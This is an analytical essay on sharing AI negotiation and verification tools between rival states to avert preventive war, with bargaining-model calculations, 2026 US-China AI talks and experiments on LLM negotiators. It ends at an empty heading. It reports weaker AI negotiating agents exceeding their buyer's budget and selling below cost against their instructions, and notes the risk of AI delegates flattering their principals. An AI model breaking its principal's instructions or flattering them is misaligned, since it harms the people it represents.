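# Sharing AI bargaining and verification tools with rivals to prevent a preventive attack

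## The offer and the problem it is meant to solve

Sharing AI bargaining and verification tools with rivals could lower the risk of war between a state that is ahead in these tools and one that is behind. Bargaining tools are AI systems that help a party find, assess and negotiate agreements. Verification tools are AI systems, with related hardware, that check whether a party is keeping an agreement. The leading state would give its rival access to its tools early, before the rival decides it would do better to attack while it still can.

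In a hypothetical case, two states face ten years of talks over missile limits, a disputed strait and tariffs. The leader, which has the better tools for now, uses one system to test thousands of draft treaties overnight and estimate which concessions the other delegation could get approved at home. Another system compares satellite images with shipping and electricity records and flags a hidden missile launcher within days. The laggard has able diplomats, human inspectors and older software. It signs the missile treaty and later discovers that the leader did better on every clause that was hard to evaluate. It also cannot tell whether the leader is cheating, though the leader would catch the laggard cheating almost at once. The tool gap, the difference in quality between the two states' tools, keeps growing, and the laggard's government comes to expect every later deal to go against it.

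Both states would still lose by a war, so there ought to be a bargain they would both prefer. The leader could promise to keep its best system out of the talks on the strait, or to accept today's division of gains for good. But in five years the leader will have every reason to use its advantage, and no court can hold it to its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them will have reason to break it later and cannot bind itself now. Even if the leader made the promise in good faith, a change of government or a bad crisis would be enough to undo it. The problem arises from a power shift, which is a change over time in what each side could win by fighting and so in what it can demand. Fighting starts to look attractive when the expected shift is large compared with the losses a war would bring.

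A state makes a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later, and a preemptive one because it believes the other side is about to strike. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since any Iraqi bomb was years away. Its air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian divisions were massed in Sinai, usually count as preemptive. Hotlines and troop withdrawals can calm a government that fears an imminent attack, but they do little for one that accepts that its rival is peaceful today and still expects to be at its mercy in five years. Sharing AI bargaining and verification tools, if it works at all, would work by narrowing the gap between the two states and so reducing the loss that the one falling behind expects.

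### What the tools do

Much of this technology exists only on paper. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published one detailed account. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes several systems for helping people and organisations reach and keep agreements.

In the sketch of automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that reads the background documents, asks the person or government it represents what matters most, and chooses a strategy. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system, which can receive private information from both sides without passing it on and searches for deals that both would like. In the missile talks, a government might tell the mediator that it could give up a certain base, something it would never admit to the other side directly. If the other side will make a matching concession,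 the mediator can propose the exchange without revealing who was ready to give up what.

The parties have a motive to lie to the mediator, and Forethought acknowledged that mathematical results rule out a complete solution. The best known is a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. Suppose that a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and that neither can be sure a sale would benefit both. Then no voluntary procedure that runs without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place. Each side gains by misstating what the good is worth to it, which prevents some worthwhile sales. Even an excellent mediator would therefore miss some bargains. Forethought hopes for a design in which lying seldom helps the liar, or in which the parties find it hard to tell when it would.

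Confidential monitoring would check compliance after an agreement is signed. Two organisations jointly engage an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reviews all the inspected organisation's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Both parties receive a report that gives the auditor's conclusions and assesses how good its access was and whether anyone tried to distort the result. The auditor's servers then delete the data. This would greatly help a treaty on missiles or AI training, because the evidence that would prove compliance is often something no military wants its rival to see. More ambitious versions would let the parties check the hardware itself, so they would not have to trust a third party to run the right program or to keep none of the data.

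Forethought considered group facilitation the most achievable of these tools today. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, already used a language model to draft statements that people with opposing views could endorse. Developers can also experiment with automated negotiation on current models, and Forethought suggested starting with matters as small as an office thermostat setting. Forethought judged that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to make an AI delegate that reliably serves its principal's deeper interests instead of flattering the principal. Language models can manage basic arbitration of disputes, but they handle conflicting evidence about physical events badly, and nobody can yet prove such a system neutral. Forethought called confidential monitoring technologically difficult, since the useful versions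 may need very high reliability. Monitoring is harder still when the inspected party is an adversary, such as an army, that doctors its records, perhaps with AI of its own.

The opening example describes a possible future, since no state today has a treaty-checking system that its rivals have cause to fear. Forethought listed earlier or better access for some actors among the ways coordination tools could shift the balance of power. It also expected commercial demand to drive the spread of negotiation tools, while monitoring tools would probably need philanthropic or government money. If that is right, a state that is behind could buy many of its bargaining tools on the open market, and a rival government's decision to share would matter most for verification tools.

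### Forms of sharing, and where the idea comes from

Under escrow, a third party holds the tools and releases them when stated conditions are met. In joint development, the two states build the tools together, so neither starts with a version the other lacks. In a staged transfer, the leader hands over the tools in parts, and each handover depends on how well the parties kept to the terms of the previous one.

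No one seems to have fully worked out a proposal for sharing these particular tools, though earlier authors wrote about AI in general. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single joint laboratory for the most advanced systems. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis and other colleagues, compares ways of sharing computing power and data, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. It lists geopolitical aims, including stronger partnerships on AI governance, among the motives for sharing. Applying these ideas to bargaining and verification tools goes beyond that work, as does the claim that sharing could prevent an attack.

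### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argued that the great powers are already in it. They reasoned that a state with the only superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could dominate everyone else, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. They also thought AI projects were fairly easy to damage, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

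Zachary Burdette and co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, put the risk much lower in the same year. Before a preventive attack looks sensible, a government must expect a shift in power that is large, close and hard to reverse. It must also think that a strike would stop the rival's programme rather than delay it by some months, which is hard to do when software can be copied and data centres stand in many places. Finally, it must accept the risk of retaliation and have given up on less drastic options such as spying, imitation or a crash programme of its own.

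History gives the doubters some support. American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Soviet officials did the same in 1969, but neither government went ahead. The preventive strikes that did happen, on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, hit states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. There is no clear case of a preventive attack on a state capable of nuclear retaliation.

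Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. Hendrycks and co-authors include both covertly sabotaging a training run and firing missiles at a data centre, which is a far larger step. Someone could think sabotage is likely and open war unlikely.

The chance of a preventive attack may be lower still for bargaining and verification tools. The 2025 debate concerned AI that might transform military power as a whole. Negotiating skill is a weaker threat, because a laggard can always refuse a treaty that would leave it worse off than fighting, provided that it can recognise one. The motive to attack becomes serious if the laggard no longer trusts itself to do that, or if the leader's tools would also help it win a war. The second possibility is realistic, since a system that finds hidden launchers for inspectors could also find them for targeting officers. On balance, the lower estimate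 seems more plausible for these tools. Even a small chance of war between great powers would justify some effort to reduce it, but perhaps not a transfer that creates large dangers of its own.

### The US–China talks of 2026

No government appears to have made a rival such an offer. The new AI dialogue between the United States and China was the obvious place to make one in 2026, but reports of those talks describe something much narrower.

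China and the US held a first session on AI in September, during their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, citing the Chinese foreign ministry, reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to keep discussing AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account with ties to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the November round might cover common grades of AI risk, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a wider framework that gives more countries a voice, but it does not list shared tools as a topic.

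Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, came closest to the subject in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Verification relies partly on testing methods, because a treaty against a dangerous capability needs an agreed way to detect it. But exchanging practices leaves each country with its own tools, whatever their quality. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would do nothing about a government that expects to fall behind.

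President Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. That belief should also make a preventive attack less likely, because a state that expects to catch up has little reason to fight over a temporary gap.

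China speaks more favorably of openness in public. On 16 November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humankind and objected to closed and exclusive circles (曾 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). She was answering a question about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and she did not offer any Chinese tools.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen a few days later and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans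 in charge of military AI*. Confidential monitoring would suit this promise because evidence of whether an officer really approved a strike, or just clicked through a machine's recommendation, would be mainly in command records that neither army will open to the other.

Meanwhile, American policy on access was moving the other way. Bessent also insisted that US laboratories keep their lead, and the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press story from 1 December. Trump and Xi still expected to meet that month at the G20 summit in Miami. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave the 27th as the date of the November round of the AI dialogue, but it is not clear whether the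 delegations met.

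## How much sharing would remove the reason to attack

Neither government offered any tools in the 2026 talks, so there is no real offer to judge. Bargaining theory gives a rough way to judge the size of an offer in advance. Political scientists built the relevant models with fleets, territory and nuclear weapons in mind, so applying them to AI tools extends that work. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates for any real pair of states.

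### A model with two periods

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) begins with a standard account of the commitment problem. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each of two periods. The territory can stand for anything in dispute, including the missile limits, strait and tariffs of the opening example. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner keeps the whole territory for the rest of the game. Both states know all the odds and costs, so neither fights because it misjudged them.

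Here the rising state is the leader in AI tools and the declining state is the laggard. Chadefaux calls them A and B in the first formal result, but the letters change places in later passages, so the names are safer. Four numbers matter:

- p1 is the leader's chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance of winning one in the second period.
- c is what a war costs the laggard, which it pays once.
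- d is the laggard's discount factor, the value it puts today on a gain that arrives next period. At d = 0.9, a gain of 1 next period is worth 0.9 now.

The derivation starts with the second period and works backwards, because neither side will believe a promise that the other would have no reason to keep later. In the second period, the laggard could fight and expect a payoff of 1 − p2 − c. The leader knows this and offers exactly that much.

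In the first period the leader can offer at most the whole territory, worth 1. The best the laggard can get from peace is therefore

1 + d(1 − p2 − c).

If it attacks at once, it wins both periods with probability 1 − p1 and pays the cost of war, so it expects

(1 + d)(1 − p1) − c.

No peaceful outcome exists when fighting beats even the best possible offer:

(1 + d)(1 − p1) − c > 1 + d(1 − p2 − c).

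Multiplying out, cancelling 1 + d from both sides and dividing by d gives

p2 > p1(1 + d)/d + c(1 − d)/d.

This is the commitment problem put as a formula.

### An example

Suppose that p1 = 0.3, d = 0.9 and c = 0.1. The laggard is behind in AI tools but is still the stronger military power, with a 70% chance of winning today. If the leader kept its tools to itself and its chance of winning rose to 0.8, the laggard would expect 1.23 from attacking now and at most 1.09 from peace. To remove the reason to attack, sharing would have to keep p2 at or below the threshold of 0.644. It would therefore have to prevent at least 0.156 of the expected 0.5 rise, or about 31%.

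The 31% refers to the odds of winning a war, which may have little to do with how much software is shared. Sharing one component that finds hidden launchers might cause most of the shift in those odds, while a large library of negotiating software might not change them at all.

Sharing negotiating software could also reduce the laggard's reason to attack. In this model, the leader makes every offer and so keeps everything the two states gain by avoiding a second-period war. Suppose equal bargaining tools let them split that gain evenly, and war would reduce the leader's payoff by 0.1 as well. The laggard would then tolerate a p2 of up to 0.744. The leader would have to close only 11% of the military shift, but in this example better bargaining tools alone would not remove the laggard's reason to attack.

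Tripling c to 0.3 makes war more frightening, yet raises the threshold only from 0.644 to 0.667. Greater fear of war makes the laggard less willing to attack today but also lets the leader offer it less in the second period, and the two effects nearly cancel.

So far the laggard has been certain that the leader would share. If it must choose between war and peace before it can find out whether the offer is genuine, its belief in the offer matters as much as the offer's size. Its expected payoff falls linearly as p2 rises, so an offer it gives a 50% chance of being genuine is worth half as much to it as a certain one. To prevent an attack, the share of the shift that the offer would close, multiplied by the probability the laggard gives it of being genuine, must be at least 0.31. An offer to close 80% of the shift therefore works if the laggard gives it at least a 39% chance of being genuine.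 An offer to close 40% needs at least 78%, and an offer to close less than 31% fails even if the laggard is certain of it. A bigger offer can make up for some distrust, though the leader would also gain more by going back on it.

All these figures assume that the leader gives up the entire territory in the first period. In the opening example, it would concede every clause on missiles, the strait and tariffs, and share tools as well. If it concedes less today, it has to share more:

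| Laggard's share of the territory in the first period | Part of the shift the leader must close | Belief needed in an offer to close 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31% | 39% |
| 90% | 53% | 67% |
| 80% | 76% | 94% |
| 70% | 98% | even certainty is not enough |

A 70-30 split matches today's odds of winning a war, so it is a natural settlement for two states that have not yet thought about AI. To keep that settlement, the leading state would have to give up nearly all of its expected gain in power.

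### More than two periods

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, once p1 is above about 0.47, the threshold for p2 exceeds 1, the highest possible probability, so no shift causes war. The exact limit is about 0.42, because a laggard facing a hopeless war in the second period would accept getting nothing rather than fight, so its payoff cannot fall below zero. Taken literally, this means that a leader already close to military parity does not need to share anything.

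That reassuring result depends on the model having only two periods. The leader can prevent an attack by conceding everything in the first period, which is more than half of the total at stake. Few real governments could concede that much, since a year of concessions is a small part of a rivalry that lasts for decades.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analysed a version with no last period, building on earlier work by the political scientist James Fearon. The leader's chance of winning rises once and then stays at its new level. War destroys a fixed share of the territory's value for good. Call that share w. If both states are patient, the laggard fights when

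shift × (1 − w) > w.

At w = 0.1, any shift above 0.11 is enough to give the laggard a reason to attack. With d = 0.9, the states are a little less patient and the limit rises to about 0.16. Counting all later periods, the laggard in the running example would expect 6.3 from attacking now and at most 3.5 from waiting. Sharing would have to close about 69% of the shift instead of 31%. An offer to close 80% would work only if the laggard thought it at least 86% likely to be real, and an offer to close 40% would fail even if the laggard had no doubts about it.

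The two results are not strictly comparable, because a war imposes a single loss on the laggard in Chadefaux's model and a loss in every later period in Powell's. But the laggard loses slightly more from war in the second calculation, so the difference in losses cannot explain why the required share more than doubles. The increase comes from the longer horizon, which also means that a leader near parity is no longer safe. If the two states begin with even odds, a rise in the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.68 is enough to cause war. The 69% figure is therefore the better guide for states that expect to face each other for a long time.

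In the longer game, the amount of sharing needed depends heavily on how destructive war would be. If war would destroy 20% of what the states are fighting over, sharing needs to close only about 38% of the shift. If it would destroy more than about 30%, the laggard would have no reason to attack even if the leader shared nothing. This fits the record of restraint towards nuclear-armed rivals. The danger is greater if the laggard's government expects to lose little by attacking, for instance because it plans to sabotage a data centre and thinks the conflict will end there. Neither model covers such a limited strike, since in both a war eliminates one of the two states.

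### Slow shifts

The analysis so far assumes that power shifts all at once, but a lead in AI tools might build up over several product generations. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, modeled shifts that last any number of periods and found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay.

The longer game with d = 0.9 and w = 0.1 shows how. Suppose the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in five yearly steps of 0.1. Each step is below the limit of about 0.16, so none would cause war if the shift stopped there. But the laggard considers all five steps together. It expects 6.3 from attacking in the first year and about 5.7 from waiting, even if the leader gives it the whole territory in each of the five years, so it attacks.

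Suppose the leader hands over its current tools once, which cancels the first year's step, and then keeps improving its own. The laggard has a reason to wait for a year, because its odds will be no worse. After that year it faces four further steps, and attacking is again worth 6.3, against about 5.9 for waiting, so the transfer has delayed the attack by one year.

Sharing every year works better than a single transfer. If the leader closed about 21% of each yearly increase in its lead, the laggard would no longer gain by attacking at the outset, provided it also received the whole territory for five years. A slow shift therefore requires less sharing in total than a sudden one, but the sharing must continue as long as the lead is growing. This is a strong reason to hand over tools repeatedly.

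The laggard also has to know how fast the gap is growing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued that a shift in power does not cause war if it comes from military investments that rivals can fully observe, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. The rising state does not begin a visible build-up because it knows that doing so would invite an attack. In their account, war requires uncertainty, and a state that hopes to change the balance of power radically has a motive to keep its investments secret or ambiguous.

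Progress in AI is hard to see from outside, so this kind of uncertainty is likely. Verification tools might reduce it if they let the laggard inspect the leader's work, and reducing it could matter as much as the tools' effect on the odds. But this sort of deterrence works only if the leader can hold back. A government may be unable to stop its companies from improving their tools for commercial reasons, even when everyone can see the improvement.

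Better information can also make war more likely. Powell pointed to Britain in the 1930s, which was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As the evidence came in, Britain grew more confident that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. A laggard with excellent monitoring might likewise learn that its worst fears about the leader were correct.

### Bargaining over power itself

States in these models divide territory, while their power changes by itself. Chadefaux thought this unrealistic, because governments often bargain directly over weapons, bases and troop positions. In a second version of the two-period model, each offer therefore divides both the territory and the capabilities that decide who would win the next war. In this version, war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

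The proof compares war with an offer in which the leader divides the territory according to today's odds and leaves the balance of capabilities where it is. In the running example, the laggard gets 0.7 now and can count on 0.6 in the second period. Together these are worth 1.24 to it, slightly more than the 1.23 it expects from war. The leader gets 0.66, compared with 0.47 from war. Both prefer this offer to war, so the leader would never make an offer that the laggard will refuse. For AI tools, keeping the balance where it is means preventing the entire expected shift in that balance, either by raising the laggard's capabilities or by holding back the leader's.

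History has examples of both methods. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept the French navy at about two-thirds the size of the British one, so as not to provoke a preventive attack. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their fleets, and the treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. Sharing tools is closer to what Russia did after its victories over Turkey in 1769 had alarmed Austria. It compensated Austria with land in the first partition of Poland, which restored the balance by making the worried state stronger. (Poland, which supplied the land, had no say.)

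These cases show that governments bargain over power. It is harder to show that the bargains prevented wars, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Chadefaux suggested that many dangerous shifts in power never appear in the record because states restrain themselves. He may be right, but the record would look much the same if few of those shifts had ever tempted anyone to attack.

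The result also depends on the leader transferring the capabilities as soon as the laggard accepts. If the leader only promises to transfer them later, the commitment problem returns.

### Where the result fails

Chadefaux went on to look for conditions under which states might still fight. Several of them describe AI tools rather well.

Some sources of power, such as training, morale, knowledge and experience, are hard to give away. A leader can copy a program in minutes, but it cannot so easily copy the experience of the analysts who use it or the skill of the engineers who will build the next version. Chadefaux replied that such things mostly multiply material strength, so a state can make up for them by giving up something material. The suggested formula is power = M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material capabilities, I is immaterial ones, and a is the weight of the material part. If the two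 count equally, a state whose immaterial strength doubles can cancel the gain by halving its material strength. If the material part has a weight of only a quarter, the state would have to give up seven-eighths of it. The reply works better for tanks than for a technology whose value lies mostly in knowledge. Still, by the same reasoning, a leader unable to transfer enough know-how could add other concessions, such as withdrawing some of its missiles.

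Some capabilities cannot be shared in small increments. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or does not, and a system that locates hidden launchers may be useless until it can find nearly all of them. The leader may then have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy the laggard and one so large that the leader, instead of the laggard, has reason to fear the future.

In the longer game, with the numbers used above, a safe deal has to leave the leader's chance of winning between about 0.10 and 0.46. Above that range the laggard prefers to attack, and below it the leader does. Suppose the leader can only keep its system, which brings its chance to 0.8, or hand all of it over. Handing it over could cut the leader's chance to 0.05, because the laggard has the larger army and might get more use from the same system. In that case, both choices fall outside the safe range and lead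 to an attack. Small indivisible pieces matter less, because Powell found that when war destroys a fixed share of the value, only a fairly large jump in power leads to fighting. A leader might therefore look for components it can release separately, or pair a large transfer with a concession from the laggard.

Many resources bring both wealth and power. A negotiating system that helps a government in treaty talks may also earn money for the company that built it, and the chips that run a monitoring system can run almost any other software. Fearon showed that states can bargain peacefully even over things that affect their future power, as long as small concessions cause only small changes in that power. Chadefaux found that this holds only if both states value the future equally. A declining state that expects its power to fall steeply demands a large concession now. A patient rising state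 can agree, because its growth will later make up for the concession, but an impatient one may prefer to fight.

On this reasoning, if autocrats are more patient than democratic leaders, the most dangerous pair is a declining autocracy and a rising democracy. Chadefaux was wary of applying this to real governments because nobody can observe their discount rates directly, and that caution seems right. The point about wealth is more secure. A leading state will resist giving up tools that its economy depends on, and will more readily share a system that does little except check treaties.

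Third parties can also spoil a bargain. A state that scraps part of its fleet to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all the others. In a simplified model with three states and no alliances, Chadefaux showed that this can make war the better choice even when everyone knows all the odds, and that the problem grows with the number of rivals. Sharing software reduces this problem because a leader that gives its rival a copy keeps its own and is no weaker against a third state. But the rival might pass the tools on or use them against one of the leader's allies, and other laggards might ask why they received nothing.

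Domestic politics may be the hardest of these obstacles to remove through bargaining. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that many in the army and on the right considered treason. A government that gives its best AI systems to a rival could face a similar accusation, and a later government may abandon the sharing schedule.

The obstacle can also lie on the laggard's side. Powell described a ruling faction that may choose war because it expects victory to improve its chances of staying in office, even though its country as a whole would do better under a settlement. Sharing tools would do little to weaken that motive, because the faction fears its opponents at home more than any shift in power between states.

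A state may also attack because peace has become too expensive. Powell cited a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would drive the country to war or some form of dictatorship. A laggard that had to spend heavily every year to hide its missiles from the leader's sensors might reason the same way. Receiving a copy of the leader's verification tools would not hide the laggard's missiles, so the spending would continue unless the two states also agreed on limits that made hiding them less important.

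## What would be handed over, and what each side would gain or risk

The calculations above represent sharing as a percentage reduction in a power shift. An actual transfer would consist of files, machines, records and training. If one part were missing, the laggard might get little use out of the rest.

### The parts of a working tool

Both kinds of tool are built around a trained AI model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A state that has the file can run the model on its own computers, study it and adapt it. The leader could instead keep the file and offer remote access, so that the laggard's officials send questions to the leader's servers and read the answers. Remote access might be good enough for comparing two tariff schedules, but in the talks over the strait, the laggard's delegation would have to enter the minimum terms it would accept into the leader's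 computer. The leader could read those terms, return slightly worse advice, or switch the service off in a crisis.

If the laggard gets the weights but no later updates, it catches up on the day of the transfer, then falls behind again. In the multi-year example above, one such transfer delayed the attack by only a year. An old model also becomes easier to exploit. Pozniak and Sania (2026) warned in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that when governments rely on a small number of AI systems, their counterparts can look for and exploit weaknesses in those systems. The leader would know last year's version better than anyone because it built that model.

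Computing power determines how much a delegation can do with the weights. The leader in the opening example tests thousands of draft treaties overnight. The laggard, with a hundredth of the chips, could run the same program but would test only a few dozen. An American offer of software to China would face this problem immediately, because Washington limits Chinese firms' access to advanced chips.

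A system that looks for hidden launchers also needs satellite images, shipping records and electricity records from the country it is checking. Without that data, even an excellent verifier would be useless to the laggard. A negotiating system uses records of earlier talks and intelligence about the other government's domestic politics. The leader would be very reluctant to share this material, especially its files on the laggard.

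Skill in using the tool can also matter a good deal, even when the model stays the same. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulated six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of one another's trade over five years, then used a formula to score the health of each economy. Every language-model negotiator ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. One of them recorded which deals had turned out well, kept profiles of its opponents, and carried both over from one five-year run to the next. Its average score rose from 58 in the first three of 20 runs to 73 in the last three. An otherwise identical negotiator that started afresh each time reached only 65.

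The same team designed both the game and the winning negotiator, and repeated the sequence only three times, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other settings. But the experiment shows how a laggard could hold an exact copy of the leader's model and still do worse. The experience in this case was text and numbers stored outside the model, so a leader could copy that too, but it could not copy the judgement of its diplomats and analysts in the same way.

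### When one side has the better negotiator

A better negotiating tool can find deals that leave more for everyone, and it can also get its owner a larger share of whatever there is. The second effect worries a laggard, and several teams have measured it, mostly in commerce.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that it was told not to exceed. Nine models played both roles against one another, over 50 products and five budget levels, for at most 30 rounds. To find the cost of having a weaker agent, the team let DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, bargain with itself, and then replaced one side with a weaker model. In the 39 cases that every pairing settled, sellers with a weaker model took in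 7% to 14% less money. Buyers with a weaker model paid only 1% to 2% more. (The sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their takings, since the goods cost them the same as before.)

The weak models also made deals that their instructions ruled out. Qwen2.5-7B did so most often, going over the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and selling below cost in about 8%. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked for it, and the seller then raised the price towards that figure, occasionally above the listed retail price. A laggard whose AI delegate made such mistakes could end up with a treaty worse than fighting, unless a human official caught them.

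People may not notice when a weaker model bargains for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let its Claude models trade their belongings in an office market. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel and carried out the trades from one. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting a small model, Haiku 4.5, instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5. Across the four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

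People with the weaker model, Haiku, hardly noticed the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, against 4.05 for deals that Opus had made. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

The participants were colleagues trading ping-pong balls and snowboards, and a foreign ministry would study a treaty far more closely. Still, the finding bears on the motive for an attack, because a laggard will not go to war over losses it does not notice. But a government that has read about such experiments may suspect a hidden loss in every treaty, including the fair ones. A copy of the leader's tool would let it check, which could be worth more to it than the better terms the tool would help it negotiate.

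Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, came closest to separating the two effects of a better tool. In their 9,840 negotiations, a buyer who privately knew what demand to expect bargained with a seller over a quantity and a total payment. Theory gives the largest joint gain possible from a contract, so the study could measure both how much of that gain the agents obtained and how they divided it. Better tools on both sides did enlarge the deal. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the strongest tier of models obtained 98.9% of the possible gain and the weakest tier 91.0%.

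Unequal tools mostly changed how the gain was divided. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, it kept about 65% of the gain. When they swapped roles, GPT-5-mini kept about 48%. The total gain was nearly the same as when two equal models bargained. This is worrying for a laggard, because the leader can get a larger part of the gain without a loss of efficiency that would make it want to share its tools.

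Two other results make the gap harder to measure. General ability did not predict how models from different companies divided the gain. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's most capable model in the study, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. A laggard could therefore receive a model that excels at mathematics and coding tests but is a soft negotiator. The instructions about patience also mattered more than the choice of model. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share went from about 26% to about 67%, depending on which side would lose more by waiting under the prompt.

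That experiment does not show that a laggard can make up for a weaker tool with a better prompt. Both sides knew the patience figures and had no reason to doubt them, whereas a rival may not believe a real government that announces how patient it is. Anthropic studied something closer to ordinary instructions and found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect after accounting for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

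Present models also make poor use of a strong position. Liang and Xu calculated that a buyer facing a much more patient seller should get about 13% of the gain, but the AI buyers got 40%. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers and sellers good or bad alternatives to a deal and varied the time pressure on them. Most of the models ignored these differences, and some conceded more when their position was strong. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that AI negotiators could usually work out what the other side wanted but seldom used this knowledge to get better terms.

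The bargaining theory in the previous section assumes that a state turns all its power into better terms. A leader that relied on today's models to negotiate would probably get less than that, so the laggard would have less to fear. This may not last as models improve. There is very little evidence from actual diplomacy. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 publications, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 that evaluate AI for foreign policy.

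### How large the gap may be

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so a laggard can have a general model of that quality even if the leader shares nothing.

Four months is short compared with some of the age gaps between models in the experiments. The seller that lost 14% in Zhu and colleagues' study used GPT-3.5, from a generation about two years older than DeepSeek-R1. The seller using Qwen2.5-14B, which came out only four months before DeepSeek-R1, lost about 7%, but that model was also far smaller, so its age cannot explain the whole loss. A laggard that ran the best open model on enough chips would probably lose less than these sellers did.

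The real gap could be wider than four months. Developers have restricted the release of the strongest models of 2026, and a government may get to use a system long before the public does. If the leader's negotiators had a model six months before its general release, and the laggard relied on open models, the gap would be about ten months. The faster AI progresses, the larger the difference in ability that a gap of any given length represents.

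China would be an unusual laggard because its own companies make several of the leading open models, including DeepSeek-R1. It would have little need for a general model from the United States, but it might lack the chips to run one at scale and a verification system backed by years of test data. There is no obvious open substitute for such a verification system.

### What a verifier is worth

A verification tool is much less useful when only one side has it. If the leader's private system detects a hidden launcher, the laggard can claim the report is fabricated, and other states have no way to tell who is right. If both sides run the same program on the same images, each can repeat the other's analysis. The leader also benefits if the laggard can check on it, because otherwise even an honest leader cannot prove that it is keeping its word.

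An example with invented numbers shows how much a verifier could matter. Suppose that the laggard gains 1 from a missile treaty if the leader keeps it, and loses 4 if the leader secretly breaks it. If the laggard can't check, it should sign only if it is at least 80% sure that the leader will comply. If it has a verifier that catches nine out of ten violations, early enough for it to withdraw without loss, it needs to be only about 29% sure. The example leaves out false alarms, which could wreck a treaty that both sides were keeping. The leader also gains, because it gets a treaty that the laggard would otherwise have turned down.

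So a leader that means to keep its agreements has a selfish reason to share verification tools, and a much weaker one to share bargaining tools. A leader that plans to cheat would share neither, so a laggard has some reason to see a refusal as a sign of bad intent.

### Seeing the shift before it happens

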